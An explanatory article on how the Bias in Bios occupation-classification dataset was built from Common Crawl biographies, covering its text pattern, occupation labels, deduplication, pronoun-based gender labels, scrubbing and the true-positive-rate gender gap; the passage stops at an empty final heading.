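# How the Bias in Bios dataset was built from Common Crawl biographies

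## What the dataset is for and where its text comes from

Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short English biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and a gender, female or male. Researchers use it to test whether an occupation classifier, a program that guesses a person's job from their biography, works as well for women as for men. Nine people at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Microsoft Research and LinkedIn built it and presented it in January 2019 at FAT*, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They labelled the biographies using a few text rules instead of by hand, and most of the dataset's peculiarities come from those rules and the text they were applied to.

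### The test and what it needs

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) starts from a problem in online recruiting. Recruiters need to know what a candidate currently does. Some networking sites keep the job title in its own field, but many people describe their work only in prose, on personal or company pages that recruiters end up reading by hand. A classifier could do this reading instead, but it could also cause harm that nobody notices. If it recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones, a search for surgeons returns too few women, and the women it missed never hear about the job.

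The researchers also wanted to test an obvious remedy called scrubbing, which deletes explicit gender indicators (first names, gendered pronouns, and titles such as Mr and Ms) before the text reaches the classifier. They compare it to the curtain that orchestras hang in front of auditioning musicians. The curtain helped, but the sound of a candidate's shoes could still reveal their gender, so orchestras also rolled out a carpet or asked people to take their shoes off. Scrubbed biographies likewise still contained signs of gender, and scrubbing reduced the differences in the classifier's results between women and men without removing them.

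De-Arteaga and colleagues needed real biographies, labeled with each person's occupation, to check the classifier's guess, and gender, to compare the two groups. An experiment they cite as a model used invented texts. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, changed only the names, and counted the callbacks. This isolates the effect of a name very cleanly, but a classifier has to learn from thousands of examples before it can be tested, and résumés that differ only in the name lack the other differences between men's and women's biographies that might remain after scrubbing.

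They also needed many biographies. If a hypothetical occupation had 1,000 biographies, 16% of them about women, a test set made from a quarter of them would include about 40 women. One extra mistake would change the women's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and if the true rate were around 60%, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 8 points. A real difference of 5 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

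A third-person biography supplies a person's occupation, their gender, and a description from which a classifier can try to predict the occupation. The paper's made-up example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which gives the occupation, and the "she" in the next sentence gives the gender. The biography goes on to describe her degree and her years of work in patient support and diabetes. The researchers hide the opening sentence from the classifier so that it can't simply copy the answer, but the pronouns stay in unless someone removes them.

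Other kinds of professional text can lack gendered pronouns, as in "I am a registered nurse" or a list of past employers. Third-person biographies are also useful because, by convention, the subject or someone who knows them writes the text, so the pronoun is probably the one the person uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore call the gender "(likely) self-identified". They acknowledge that they cannot be sure who wrote any given biography, and that a binary label erases people who fit neither value.

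### Common Crawl

The biographies came from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 so that researchers and small companies could work with the kind of web data that only large search companies had. A crawl is one round of copying, in which a program called a crawler requests each page on a long list of web addresses, much as a browser would, and stores what comes back. Some weeks later, the crawler starts again with a partly different list.

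Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl, or 371.19 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The similar August crawl took two weeks and covered 40.2 million hosts, or roughly, separate websites, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Crawls from around the time of the study had, if anything, more pages. *CCNet* (2019), a paper on extracting clean text from the archive, puts a typical crawl at about 3 billion pages and the plain text of the February 2019 crawl at 24 terabytes. Bias in Bios draws on sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018.

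Even so, Common Crawl covers a "very, very small" share of the web, according to its main engineer, who is quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). That share is also not a random sample. In recent years the crawler has favoured sites that many other sites link to, directly or through a few intermediate sites, and has taken more pages from the better-connected ones. A surgeon's profile on a big hospital's website is therefore more likely to be included than the same text on a personal page that nobody links to. The selection worked differently before 2017. From 2013 to 2016, Common Crawl relied mainly on lists of addresses donated by other organisations, including the search engine start-up blekko. The sixteen crawls include some from before and some from after the change, so the biographies come from samples of the web selected in two different ways.

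The crawls are also skewed towards English, which is convenient for a dataset of English biographies. This is partly because the crawler runs from the United States, and a site with several languages may serve it the English version. According to Baack's account of the current system, about half the addresses in any crawl come from earlier crawls. A search over sixteen crawls will therefore find the same biography repeatedly, so the builders had to remove duplicates.

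### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl publishes every crawl in more than one format. Its WARC (Web ARChive) files contain each page's full HTML, including the code that marks headings, links and table cells, along with a record of the exchange with the server. Its WET files contain only the text left after a program strips out the code. For August 2026, the compressed WARC files take up 84.78 tebibytes and the WET files 5.84, about a fifteenth as much. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the WET files, the natural choice for collecting sentences from sixteen crawls.

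Common Crawl's guide *Get Started* shows this loss by printing the opening of Wikipedia's article on Saturn in both forms. The raw capture is 636,034 bytes and the plain text is 80,489, though the comparison is rough because the captures are fourteen months apart. The plain text opens with the page title, followed by items such as "Jump to content", "Main menu", "move to sidebar", "hide", "Navigation", "Random article" and "Donate", long before anything about the planet. A browser shows these words in a menu, where readers ignore them, but the WET file doesn't mark them as a menu. The WET file also loses the layout, so it doesn't show which text was in a sidebar, which was a caption, or, on a staff page, which name belonged to which photograph.

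The conversion does keep line breaks between the separate blocks of a page, so each of those menu items has a line to itself. The extraction depends on these breaks, because the builders' filter looked for lines that begin with something resembling a person's name followed by "is a" and a job title. In a file without headings or paragraph marks, the start of a line is the only sign that a new piece of text is beginning.

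It is not a very reliable sign. *esCorpius* (2022), a paper on a Spanish corpus whose makers avoided WET files for this reason, reports that the conversion often breaks text into unconnected pieces or runs it together with unrelated material. If the heading "Our team" lands on the same line before Nancy Lee's name, the line no longer begins with a name and the filter skips it. If a line break falls right after "registered nurse", the line has a job title but no text to predict it from. The filter can only drop these two lines, so the dataset loses some biographies. It is worse if the next employee's biography runs on from hers, because the combined text can end up in the dataset and give the classifier two people's careers under one label, possibly with both a "she" and a "he".

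Common Crawl knew about the weaknesses in its conversion of web pages to plain text. When Smatanik (2016) asked how the conversion worked in *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, a thread on the organisation's mailing list, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel replied that it was "not perfect", particularly in detecting a page's character encoding, and that better tools existed. According to Common Crawl's *Errata*, the detection did not work at all before the November 2016 crawl for pages in any encoding other than the standard UTF-8. Accented letters on those pages could come out garbled, so a name pattern was presumably more likely to miss names like José or Zoë in the earlier crawls than in the later ones. The *Errata* also show that Common Crawl did not label pages by language until crawl 2018-39. For most or all of the sixteen crawls, then, the builders could not just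 ask for the English pages and had to rely on the English phrase in their filter to find them.

People who build training data for language models have largely moved away from WET files. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu text in them, extracted the text from the raw HTML instead, and got a better model. Menu text matters less here because the filter discards items like "Donate" that don't begin with a name and a job title. A finding by Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, is more relevant. They ran three text extractors over the same raw pages and put the output through the same quality filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. Their filters were very different from the biography filter, so the figure does not apply here. Still, it suggests that besides saving disk space, using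 WET files gave a noticeably different set of people than the same rules would have selected from another extraction of the same pages.

### Labelling by rule

Researchers usually label text by paying people to read it. Two or three annotators label each item following written instructions, and the researchers check how often they agree. At half a minute per biography, one pass through 400,000 biographies would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year and eight months of full-time work for one person. That would be expensive but possible. However, somebody would first have to find the biographies among billions of pages, most of which aren't biographies.

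A single rule both finds the biographies and labels them. If a line fits the pattern, it counts as a biography, and the job title inside the pattern becomes its label. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, treats every line alike, and can be rerun by anyone with the code. But it matches wording without checking meaning, so a television synopsis that introduces a fictional character as a surgeon fits as well as a real surgeon's profile. A human annotator would usually catch this error, but the rule makes it every time, so such errors do not average out as the dataset grows.

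Precision and recall measure how well such a rule works. Precision is the share of the rule's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Suppose 50 lines in a sample of web text are biographies, and a rule picks out 10 lines, 9 of which are biographies. Its precision is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its recall is 9 out of 50, or 18%.

That recall looks dreadful, and on a small collection it would be. Over a whole crawl the sums come out differently. Imagine 2 billion pages, of which 2 million hold a usable biography, and two rules: a strict one that finds a fifth of the biographies and misfires on one page in 200,000, and a loose one that finds four fifths but misfires on one page in 1,000. (All these figures are invented.)

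| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real biographies found | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| False matches | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Precision | 98% | 44% |
| Recall | 20% | 80% |

The crawl has about a thousand pages without a biography for every page with one. A loose rule that wrongly matches just one in 1,000 of those pages therefore produces about as many false matches as there are biographies in the whole crawl, and more than the 1.6 million biographies it finds. The strict rule misses 1.6 million people but still yields more text than the test needs, and if it didn't, the builders could run it on another crawl. Fixing the loose rule's output would be harder, because someone would have to read millions of entries to remove the false matches, which is the work the rule was supposed to save.

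False matches also distort the measurement. If 4 of the 40 women in the test portion of that invented occupation were labeled with the wrong job, a perfect classifier would name the real job of all 40 but be marked correct on only 36, or 90%. If the men's labels were all correct, it would score 100% on the men, and the test would show a ten-point gender gap even though the classifier is equally accurate for both.

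But low recall does little harm only if the biographies the rule misses resemble the ones it finds. The test computes a separate success rate for each gender, so finding fewer women than men makes the women's rate noisier but doesn't bias it. The measured gap would describe only people with a certain style of opening sentence if, for example, female surgeons who open with "is a surgeon" also write the rest of their biographies differently from those who open some other way, and male surgeons do not. Adding more crawls would then make the estimate more precise without correcting this. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that their collection does not contain every online biography and that its subjects differ from the workforce at large, and they consider neither point likely to undermine their findings. That seems fair for the finding that classifiers trained on such text treat women and men differently.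 The size of the gap in any one occupation is less certain, since they published no precision or recall for their rules.

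## How biographies were found and given an occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote a text pattern to find biographies, shortened the list of job titles to 28, merged variants of the same job, removed duplicate biographies, and cut the sentence that stated each person's occupation. Their example of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee, illustrates each step.

### The pattern

A line counts as a biography if it begins with a name-like pattern of two capitalised words, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title, optionally with another word before the title. The titles come from the Standard Occupational Classification, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list used to classify jobs consistently across government surveys.

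Nancy Lee's biography begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." This line matches the pattern because her name is two capitalised words, "is a" follows, "registered" fills the optional slot, and "nurse" is a job title. The rest of the line becomes her biography. A line in a WET file is normally one paragraph, so a second paragraph about her would be lost unless it also matched the pattern.

The published description of a name as "two capitalised words" must be incomplete, because the rule for removing duplicates compares middle names, which two-word names don't have. The exact pattern is in a script called download_bios.py, which Microsoft names but doesn't quote in its instructions for running the published code. Without the script, the best evidence is its output. *BIOS_sampled*, an online table of 100 records in the dataset's format, includes people with middle names and initials, with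 "Dr." before the name, and with degrees after it. Unless these records come from an altered version of the code, the real pattern was looser than the published description.

The same records suggest that the optional slot holds only one word. If so, "is a freelance journalist" passes, but "is an award-winning freelance journalist" does not.

### The 28 occupations

The builders counted job titles in a small part of Common Crawl and kept the 28 most frequent. They don't explain why they stopped at 28. They also merged some titles, giving the example of "economics professor", which became professor. *BIOS_sampled* includes both the original title and the final label, so it shows a few more merges. Merging "trial attorney" into attorney seems harmless, but merging "psychotherapist" into psychologist is more doubtful, since many American psychotherapists are counsellors or social workers who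 aren't licensed as psychologists.

Merging can also hide differences in rank. All 32 professors in *BIOS_sampled* are assistant or associate professors. This may be due to how the records were chosen, but if the whole dataset is similar, most people in its largest occupation have not reached the top academic rank.

The Bias in Bios paper gives exact counts only for professors and rappers. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) printed counts for all 28 occupations in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, using a copy of the dataset with 567 more biographies than the Bias in Bios paper reports. They evidently swapped the headings for women and men, since their table lists 17,263 male nurses and 1,738 female ones. The table below uses the corrected headings. With this correction, 14.8% of surgeons are women, close to the 14.6% that De-Arteaga and colleagues report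 for their test data.

| Occupation | Biographies | Women | Occupation | Biographies | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor | 118,487 | 45% | filmmaker | 7,026 | 33% |
| physician | 41,103 | 49% | software engineer | 6,933 | 16% |
| attorney | 32,713 | 38% | accountant | 5,664 | 37% |
| photographer | 24,382 | 36% | composer | 5,621 | 16% |
| journalist | 20,006 | 49% | dietitian | 3,985 | 93% |
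| nurse | 19,001 | 91% | comedian | 2,817 | 21% |
| psychologist | 18,477 | 62% | chiropractor | 2,678 | 26% |
| teacher | 16,273 | 60% | pastor | 2,535 | 24% |
| dentist | 14,813 | 35% | paralegal | 1,771 | 85% |
| surgeon | 13,660 | 15% | yoga teacher | 1,667 | 84% |
| architect | 10,156 | 24% | DJ | 1,490 | 14% |
| painter | 7,760 | 46% | interior designer | 1,467 | 81% |
| model | 7,539 | 83% | personal trainer | 1,438 | 46% |
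| poet | 7,035 | 49% | rapper | 1,410 | 10% |

People in these jobs need to attract clients, patients, students or an audience, so they have a reason to put a biography online. The dataset does not include cashiers, cleaners or lorry drivers.

### Removing duplicates

After settling on the list of 28 occupations, the builders ran the pattern over all sixteen crawls and kept only the lines with one of those occupations. They then removed duplicates, since some pages appeared in several crawls and some people had biographies on more than one page.

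Two biographies count as duplicates if they have the same first name, last name and occupation, and either there is no middle name or one middle name is the beginning of the other. For example, if a hospital's website describes a nurse called Nancy T. Lee and a clinic's website describes a nurse called Nancy Theresa Lee, the builders keep only one of the biographies, because "T" is the beginning of "Theresa". They would keep both if the clinic's nurse were called Nancy Ann Lee.

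A Nancy Lee with no middle name would presumably match both Nancy Theresa Lee and Nancy Ann Lee, who don't match each other. The number of biographies kept could then depend on the order in which the program compares them. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't discuss this case or say which copy of a duplicate they kept.

The rule compares names but not the text of the biographies, so it can merge different people and miss duplicates. Two different nurses called Nancy Lee are treated as one person. If one Nancy Lee is a nurse on one page and a teacher on another, she stays in the dataset twice, with two labels. Near-copies under different names also stay. At least five attorneys in *BIOS_sampled* have almost the same biography, which lists their years of experience, where they may practise and what they specialise in, as if it came from a template. If some of these texts are in the training data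 and others are in the test data, a few test examples will be very easy for the classifier.

### Cutting the first sentence

Each record in the dataset contains the full biography and a number called start_pos, the length of the first sentence. The classifier gets only the text after that point. In Nancy Lee's biography, this removes the first 32 characters, so the input begins "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998." The classifier has to predict "nurse" from this and a final sentence about her experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes, although "surgeon" or "dietitian" would also be plausible.

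In about one in seven records in *BIOS_sampled*, the occupation word still appears in the text left after the cut, for example where a law firm writes "Attorney" before the person's surname. These repeats make the task easier than it looks. They would distort the comparison between women and men only if they were more common, or more helpful, for one group.

Cutting the first sentence sometimes removes too much. In one record, the web page had no space after the first full stop, so the second sentence was cut too. Many professional biographies also give the person's employer and speciality in the first sentence, so cutting it removes these clues from the classifier's input.

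### Size and split

The published dataset has 397,340 biographies. The most common occupation is professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the least common is rapper, with 1,406. The biographies range from 18 to 194 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), with a median of 72. Nancy Lee's three-sentence biography has 36. Some biographies on the web are far longer than 194 tokens, so the builders probably set a maximum length, though the paper doesn't mention one.

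The researchers used 258,370 biographies (65%) for training, 39,635 (10%) for validation (checking a classifier while it is still being adjusted), and 99,335 (25%) for the final test. They stratified the split by occupation, dividing each occupation in these proportions, because some occupations have very few women or very few men, and the validation and test parts need enough of both.

The size of the test part helps more with this than stratifying does. A random split would put about 350 rappers in the test part, give or take 16, and stratifying removes that variation. But it doesn't control how many of those rappers are women. Prost and colleagues' copy has 136 women rappers, so the test part would get about 34 of them, give or take 5. A smaller test part would have had fewer.

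### Hard cases

Because the pattern checks only wording, small changes in an opening sentence matter a lot. These invented openings show what the published rule would do with them:

| Opening words | Result |
|---|---|
| I am a registered nurse | No match, because there is no name |
| Nancy Lee was a nurse | No match |
| Nancy Lee works as a nurse | No match |
| Nancy Lee is a former nurse | nurse |
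| Nancy Lee is a nurse and attorney | nurse |
| Nancy Lee is an attorney and nurse | attorney |
| Nancy Lee is a software architect | architect |
| New York is a model for other cities | model |

Most lines like the last one presumably drop out when the builders look for a "he" or "she" to set the gender label, but the software architect stays in. De-Arteaga and colleagues came across the same ambiguity when they gave their neural network part of Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography, in which Gates is Microsoft's "chief software architect". The network relied heavily on "software" and "architect" and sensibly predicted software engineer. If the biography had opened with "is a software architect", the rule would have labeled Gates an architect, like people who design buildings, and the network's prediction would have counted as wrong.

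Each biography gets only one label, so people with two jobs are a problem even when the sentence is clear. The order of the words determines which job becomes the label. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which still uses all 28 labels, asks language models to choose between the labelled occupation and one fixed alternative. The pairs include nurse and physician, attorney and paralegal, and DJ and rapper. If someone is both a DJ and a rapper, both answers are right, but only the labelled one counts as correct.

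Leaving out "was a" should exclude most obituaries, but some biographies of dead people use the present tense. *BIOS_sampled* includes one of El Greco, who died four centuries ago, with the phrase "is a Spanish painter". It also includes one of Bess Crawford, a nurse on the French front in 1918 who solves murders and is clearly a character in a novel.

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the occupation labels. Of the 100 records in *BIOS_sampled*, four look clearly mislabeled: three people who seem to be fictional characters, and a former interior designer who now writes. A few others are debatable, such as a nurse who works as a project manager. If the sample were random, the true share of clear errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. It probably isn't random, since it has exactly 50 women and 50 men, and only one physician when about ten would be expected from the full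 dataset. It therefore gives only a very rough idea of how common such errors are.

### Who is in the dataset, and whether it matters

Whether De-Arteaga and colleagues are right that the dataset's coverage is unlikely to undermine their findings depends on the finding.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than two hundred datasets, describes two ways to represent groups. A benchmark often includes them in equal numbers, so that researchers can compare results across groups reliably. A census-type dataset includes them in proportion to the population. Bias in Bios does neither. It has 84 times as many professors as rappers, and the mix of women and men in each occupation depends on which biographies the pattern found.

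Missing people and wrong labels matter little when comparing classifiers on the same biographies. Prost and colleagues, for example, tested several ways of removing gender information from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a classifier. With ordinary embeddings, the success rates for women and men differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points across occupations. A standard "debiasing" method increased the difference to 11.9 points, and a stronger version reduced it to 6.9. All the classifiers used the same biographies, so flaws in the dataset can't explain why one did better than another. The ranking might still change on a different kind of text.

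A mismatch between the dataset and the workforce is a bigger problem for any result that depends on how many women work in an occupation. In one of the paper's examples, 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data are women, and a classifier recognises 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. If 30% of surgeons were women and the two success rates stayed the same, women would make up 24.8% of those found. Their share falls in both cases, so the dataset doesn't have to match the workforce to show a drop, but it does for the 11.6% figure to hold.

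The success rates might not stay the same, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers tend to identify women's occupations less accurately, relative to men's, in occupations where women are scarcer. They link this to "existing gender imbalances in occupations", but they measured the imbalances in the biographies they collected, not in employment statistics. If the pattern finds proportionally fewer female surgeons than there are in hospitals, a classifier trained on those biographies may be worse at recognising them than one trained on a more representative collection. The paper therefore gives good evidence that classifiers can make an imbalance worse, but its figures can't be used to estimate what would happen to real surgeons.

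### Other languages

In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) used the method to build Spanish, French and German versions from the same set of crawls. For English, they used the existing dataset.

| Language | Biographies | Occupations | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397,907 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 82,863 | 72 | 2.7 |
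| French | 59,490 | 27 | 2.5 |
| German | 12,976 | 27 | 3.5 |

They changed two parts of the pattern. To find names, they used spaCy, a free language-processing library with models that recognise people's names. This makes particular sense for German, which capitalises every noun, so two capitalised words in a row are often not a name. They also searched for both the masculine and feminine forms of job titles, such as "doctor" and "doctora" in Spanish. A search for "doctor" alone would have missed women who use the feminine form.

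Even so, men outnumber women by far more than in English. Zhao and colleagues don't establish why. The counts alone don't show whether these parts of the web have fewer biographies of women, or whether the lists of titles or the name recognition missed more women than men.

Some occupation labels in the Spanish version also overlap. It has separate labels for lawyer and attorney, and for doctor and physician, so a classifier can choose the wrong label even when it identifies the right kind of work. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' classifier got about 64% of the Spanish biographies right, compared with 83% of the English ones, though the Spanish data also had more occupations and far fewer training examples.

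Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021) report in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* that Common Crawl lacked suitable biographies in Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, so they collected English biographies and translated them with Google Translate. This gave them text to test a classifier on, but it covers only people who had English biographies online and describes them as English biographies do. The translated dataset therefore can't show any differences between how Hindi and English biographies present women and men.

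## How gender was inferred from pronouns

The builders took each biography's gender label from its pronouns.

### Why pronouns

Calling this gender "(likely) self-identified" assumes that people usually write their own online biographies, and De-Arteaga and colleagues offer no evidence about who writes them. People plausibly write their own for a personal website or a university staff page, but someone else wrote some of the records in *BIOS_sampled*, including the one about El Greco and the one about the fictional nurse, whose pronouns a novelist chose. The near-identical attorney biographies may come from a directory, where a clerk or a program could have picked the pronoun from the first name. The pronoun could still be right in such cases, but it isn't the person's own account of their gender.

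The case also depends on English pronouns being gendered. "He" and "she" are, but a writer can avoid both by repeating the surname, or by using "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe". A gendered pronoun can also refer to someone other than the biography's subject. *Gender Bias in Text* (2022) describes this problem in a search for sentences that contain an occupation and a pronoun, and suggests coreference resolution, software that works out whom each pronoun refers to.

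Even a pronoun that does refer to the subject may not match their gender. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng and Mackey, 2021), which two of the dataset's builders co-wrote, distinguishes gender identity, the gender a person feels themselves to be, from gender expression, the way they present it to others. The pronoun in a biography may match neither. A non-binary nurse might accept "she" on a clinic's website to avoid a conversation with the manager. A manager who has only seen a photograph might write "he" about a nurse who uses "she", and the label would then be based on the manager's guess. The crawls also span 2014 to 2018, so someone who changed both pronoun and first name in those years could be in the dataset twice, once under each gender, because the rule for duplicates compares first names.

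Several of the dataset's builders were more cautious in a follow-up paper, *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga et al., 2019). It keeps the phrase "(likely) self-identified", but adds in a footnote that people should report their own gender and that inferring it can be "both inaccurate and reductive". *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) drops the claim of self-identification, noting that nobody collected self-identified gender, and treats the label as a record of the pronouns used.

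That last reading is the safest, and it is enough for some purposes. A researcher needs only the pronoun to test whether a classifier treats "she" biographies differently from "he" biographies. A claim about women and men also depends on the pronoun matching the person's gender. It presumably does in the great majority of these biographies, though nobody has measured how many.

### Mixed and missing pronouns

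Neither the paper nor Microsoft's instructions for the published code explains what happens to the biographies that contain both "he" and "she", or to those that contain neither. The instructions describe the gender only as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". One journalist's record in *BIOS_sampled* contains no "she" and only one "her", but is labelled female, so possessives seem to count.

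The choice of rule matters in short texts. These invented sentences show what three reasonable rules would do:

| Text | Most frequent pronoun | First pronoun | Discard mixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trained in Leeds and runs her own clinic. | female | female | female |
| She tells each patient that his comfort and his time matter. | male | female | discarded |
| After his death, she took over her father's clinic. | female | male | discarded |
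| Lee trained in Leeds and runs a clinic there. | no label | no label | no label |

*GeBioToolkit* (2019), a tool for collecting Wikipedia biographies, infers gender from the most frequent pronoun. It cites a test on 500 articles in which this rule labelled 488, all correctly, and left out 12 that had no pronouns. The rule may be less reliable on Bias in Bios, where the median text has 72 tokens and may have only two or three pronouns. A long Wikipedia article can have dozens, so a stray "his" doesn't change the result.

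The one published check on the dataset's own labels covered only 20 random records. Researchers labelled them by hand for *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-search models, and agreed with the dataset every time. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a check of this size would still find no errors about 36% of the time. Because the researchers worked from the text, they could notice a pronoun that referred to someone other than the biography's subject, but they could not tell if the writer had used the wrong pronoun for the subject.

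### Biographies that use "they", "xe" or "hir"

Cheng and Mackey used the same pattern to collect biographies of people whom the binary label leaves out, using non-binary pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir". Since "they" often refers to several people, Cheng and Mackey read a sample of 2,000 "they" biographies by hand to find the ones about a single person. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies. It had 21, compared with 10,677 for professors with "she" in the same analysis.

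Those two numbers don't give the share of professors who are non-binary. The 10,677 appear to be about a fifth of the 53,438 women professors in Prost and colleagues' corrected counts, and the hand-reading covered only a sample of the "they" texts. In addition, people who use "they" among friends may be described as "he" or "she" on their employer's website.

Cheng and Mackey tested whether a classifier recognises professors more readily when their biographies are worded more like women's. Among the 21 professors, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.36, depending on the method. With so few people, it would need to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so they could conclude very little. Adding a third gender label to the original dataset would have the same problem. If a quarter of those 21 professors went into the test set, it would contain about five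 of them, and even fewer people with the third label from any other occupation.

It is unclear how the original rule handles a biography that refers to its subject as "they". If the text contains no other pronouns, it presumably gets no label and is left out of the dataset. If it also mentions a colleague and "his" laboratory, it might be kept and labelled male.

### How many women and men

In the main ready-made copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset, 53.9% of the biographies are labelled male and 46.1% female, but the split varies widely between occupations. The table shows the eight most uneven occupations, using Prost and colleagues' counts with the swapped headings for women and men corrected. Independent figures in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) support this correction. Women make up 15% of the surgeons and 91% of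 the nurses in the training data of its medical subset.

The last two columns estimate how many people of the less common gender would be in a 25% test split, and how much their measured success rate would typically vary by chance if the true rate were 60%.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Scarcer gender in test part | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dietitian | 3,696 | 289 | 72 men | 6 points |
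| nurse | 17,263 | 1,738 | 435 men | 2 points |
| paralegal | 1,503 | 268 | 67 men | 6 points |
| yoga teacher | 1,408 | 259 | 65 men | 6 points |
| rapper | 136 | 1,274 | 34 women | 8 points |
| DJ | 211 | 1,279 | 53 women | 7 points |
| surgeon | 2,023 | 11,637 | 506 women | 2 points |
| software engineer | 1,096 | 5,837 | 274 women | 3 points |

A measured 10-point difference between female and male surgeons is therefore fairly reliable, but the same difference between female and male rappers could easily be due to chance.

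The imbalance also means that a person's occupation helps predict their gender. Someone who knew only the occupations could guess "woman" for every nurse and be right 91% of the time, and "man" for every surgeon and be right 85% of the time. For professors, the largest group, guessing "man" is right only 55% of the time. Guessing the more common gender in each occupation is right about 62% of the time over the whole dataset, as *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) points out, compared with 54% for always guessing "man". Removing pronouns can't lower the accuracy of gender guesses below that 62% as long as the text still reveals the occupation, which it must for the classifier to work.

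### Scrubbing and what survives it

De-Arteaga and colleagues scrub a biography by deleting the subject's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. The records in *BIOS_sampled* have an underscore in place of each deleted word. At least one surname is also missing from these records, though the paper mentions deleting only first names. The list does not include "Miss", "wife", "mother" or the names of women's colleges.

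The researchers tested whether scrubbed biographies still reveal gender by training classifiers to predict it. They trained on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, 42,000 biographies in all, so that occupation could not be used to predict gender and guessing would be right half the time. On a similarly balanced test set, a bag-of-words model, a simple classifier based only on which words occur, was right for 65.5% of biographies, and a neural network for 68.2%.

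The description of this sample doesn't match the published counts. In Prost and colleagues' table, only 17 occupations have at least 1,000 biographies of each gender in the entire dataset, and only about 15 would in the training part. The builders may have used a lower threshold or repeated some biographies. Cheng and Mackey's work still supports the result. They gave women and men equal weight within each occupation and also reached 68% accuracy. When they kept only words unrelated to the occupation, accuracy still averaged 61%.

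Newer language models seem to recover more gender information. Jourdan and colleagues trained one, RoBERTa, to predict gender, and its accuracy fell only from 99% to 90% when they removed the explicit indicators. Part of that 90% comes from occupation, because they didn't balance the data. They also removed names differently, replacing first names on a fixed list with "Sam", so unlisted names would have stayed in. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) reports accuracies of 74.5% to 80.2% on scrubbed biographies with several embedding models.

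De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, across repeated runs, their gender-predicting network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In every occupation, the occupation classifier trained on scrubbed text gave more weight to "women" than the one trained on unscrubbed text. It apparently used other words in place of the missing pronouns.

Adding those five words to the list would help a little, but so many words correlate somewhat with gender that the researchers thought it unfeasible to delete them all. Some of those words may also describe the job. For example, if female and male physicians tend to have different specialities, deleting the specialities would remove both gender information and the best evidence that the person is a physician.

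### The true positive rate gender gap

The true positive rate (TPR) for women in an occupation is the share of women with that occupation label whom the classifier assigns to it. The TPR gender gap is the women's rate minus the men's:

Gap = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

With the bag-of-words classifier's rates for surgeons, 54.5% and 71%, the gap is −16.5 percentage points.

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, because 54.5% of the female surgeons are correctly identified, compared with 71% of the male surgeons. The ratio of these two rates is 0.77, so the number of women for every 100 men falls from 17.1 to 13.1.

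The same thing happens in any occupation where the less common gender has the lower rate, and De-Arteaga and colleagues call it compounding the imbalance. If a second classifier with the same two rates screened the surgeons the first one had correctly identified, women's share would fall to 9.2%. The researchers simulated ten such rounds, in which the gap varied with women's share, and the imbalance kept growing.

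The pattern seen for surgeons also holds across the 28 occupations, where the correlation between the share of women and the gap was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier tested. Scrubbing lowered the correlation to between 0.71 and 0.74 and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. In Prost and colleagues' version of the test, scrubbing reduced the average size of the gap from 9.1 to 7.0 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

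In another experiment, De-Arteaga and colleagues isolated the effect of the pronouns by removing first names from the test biographies and swapping "he" with "she", along with the other gender indicators, while leaving everything else unchanged. The swap changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions, depending on the classifier. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier recognised as rappers only after the swap, it had originally classified 14.7% as models. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that the pronouns themselves affect predictions, and it holds whether or not they match anyone's gender identity.

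### How wrong gender labels distort the gap

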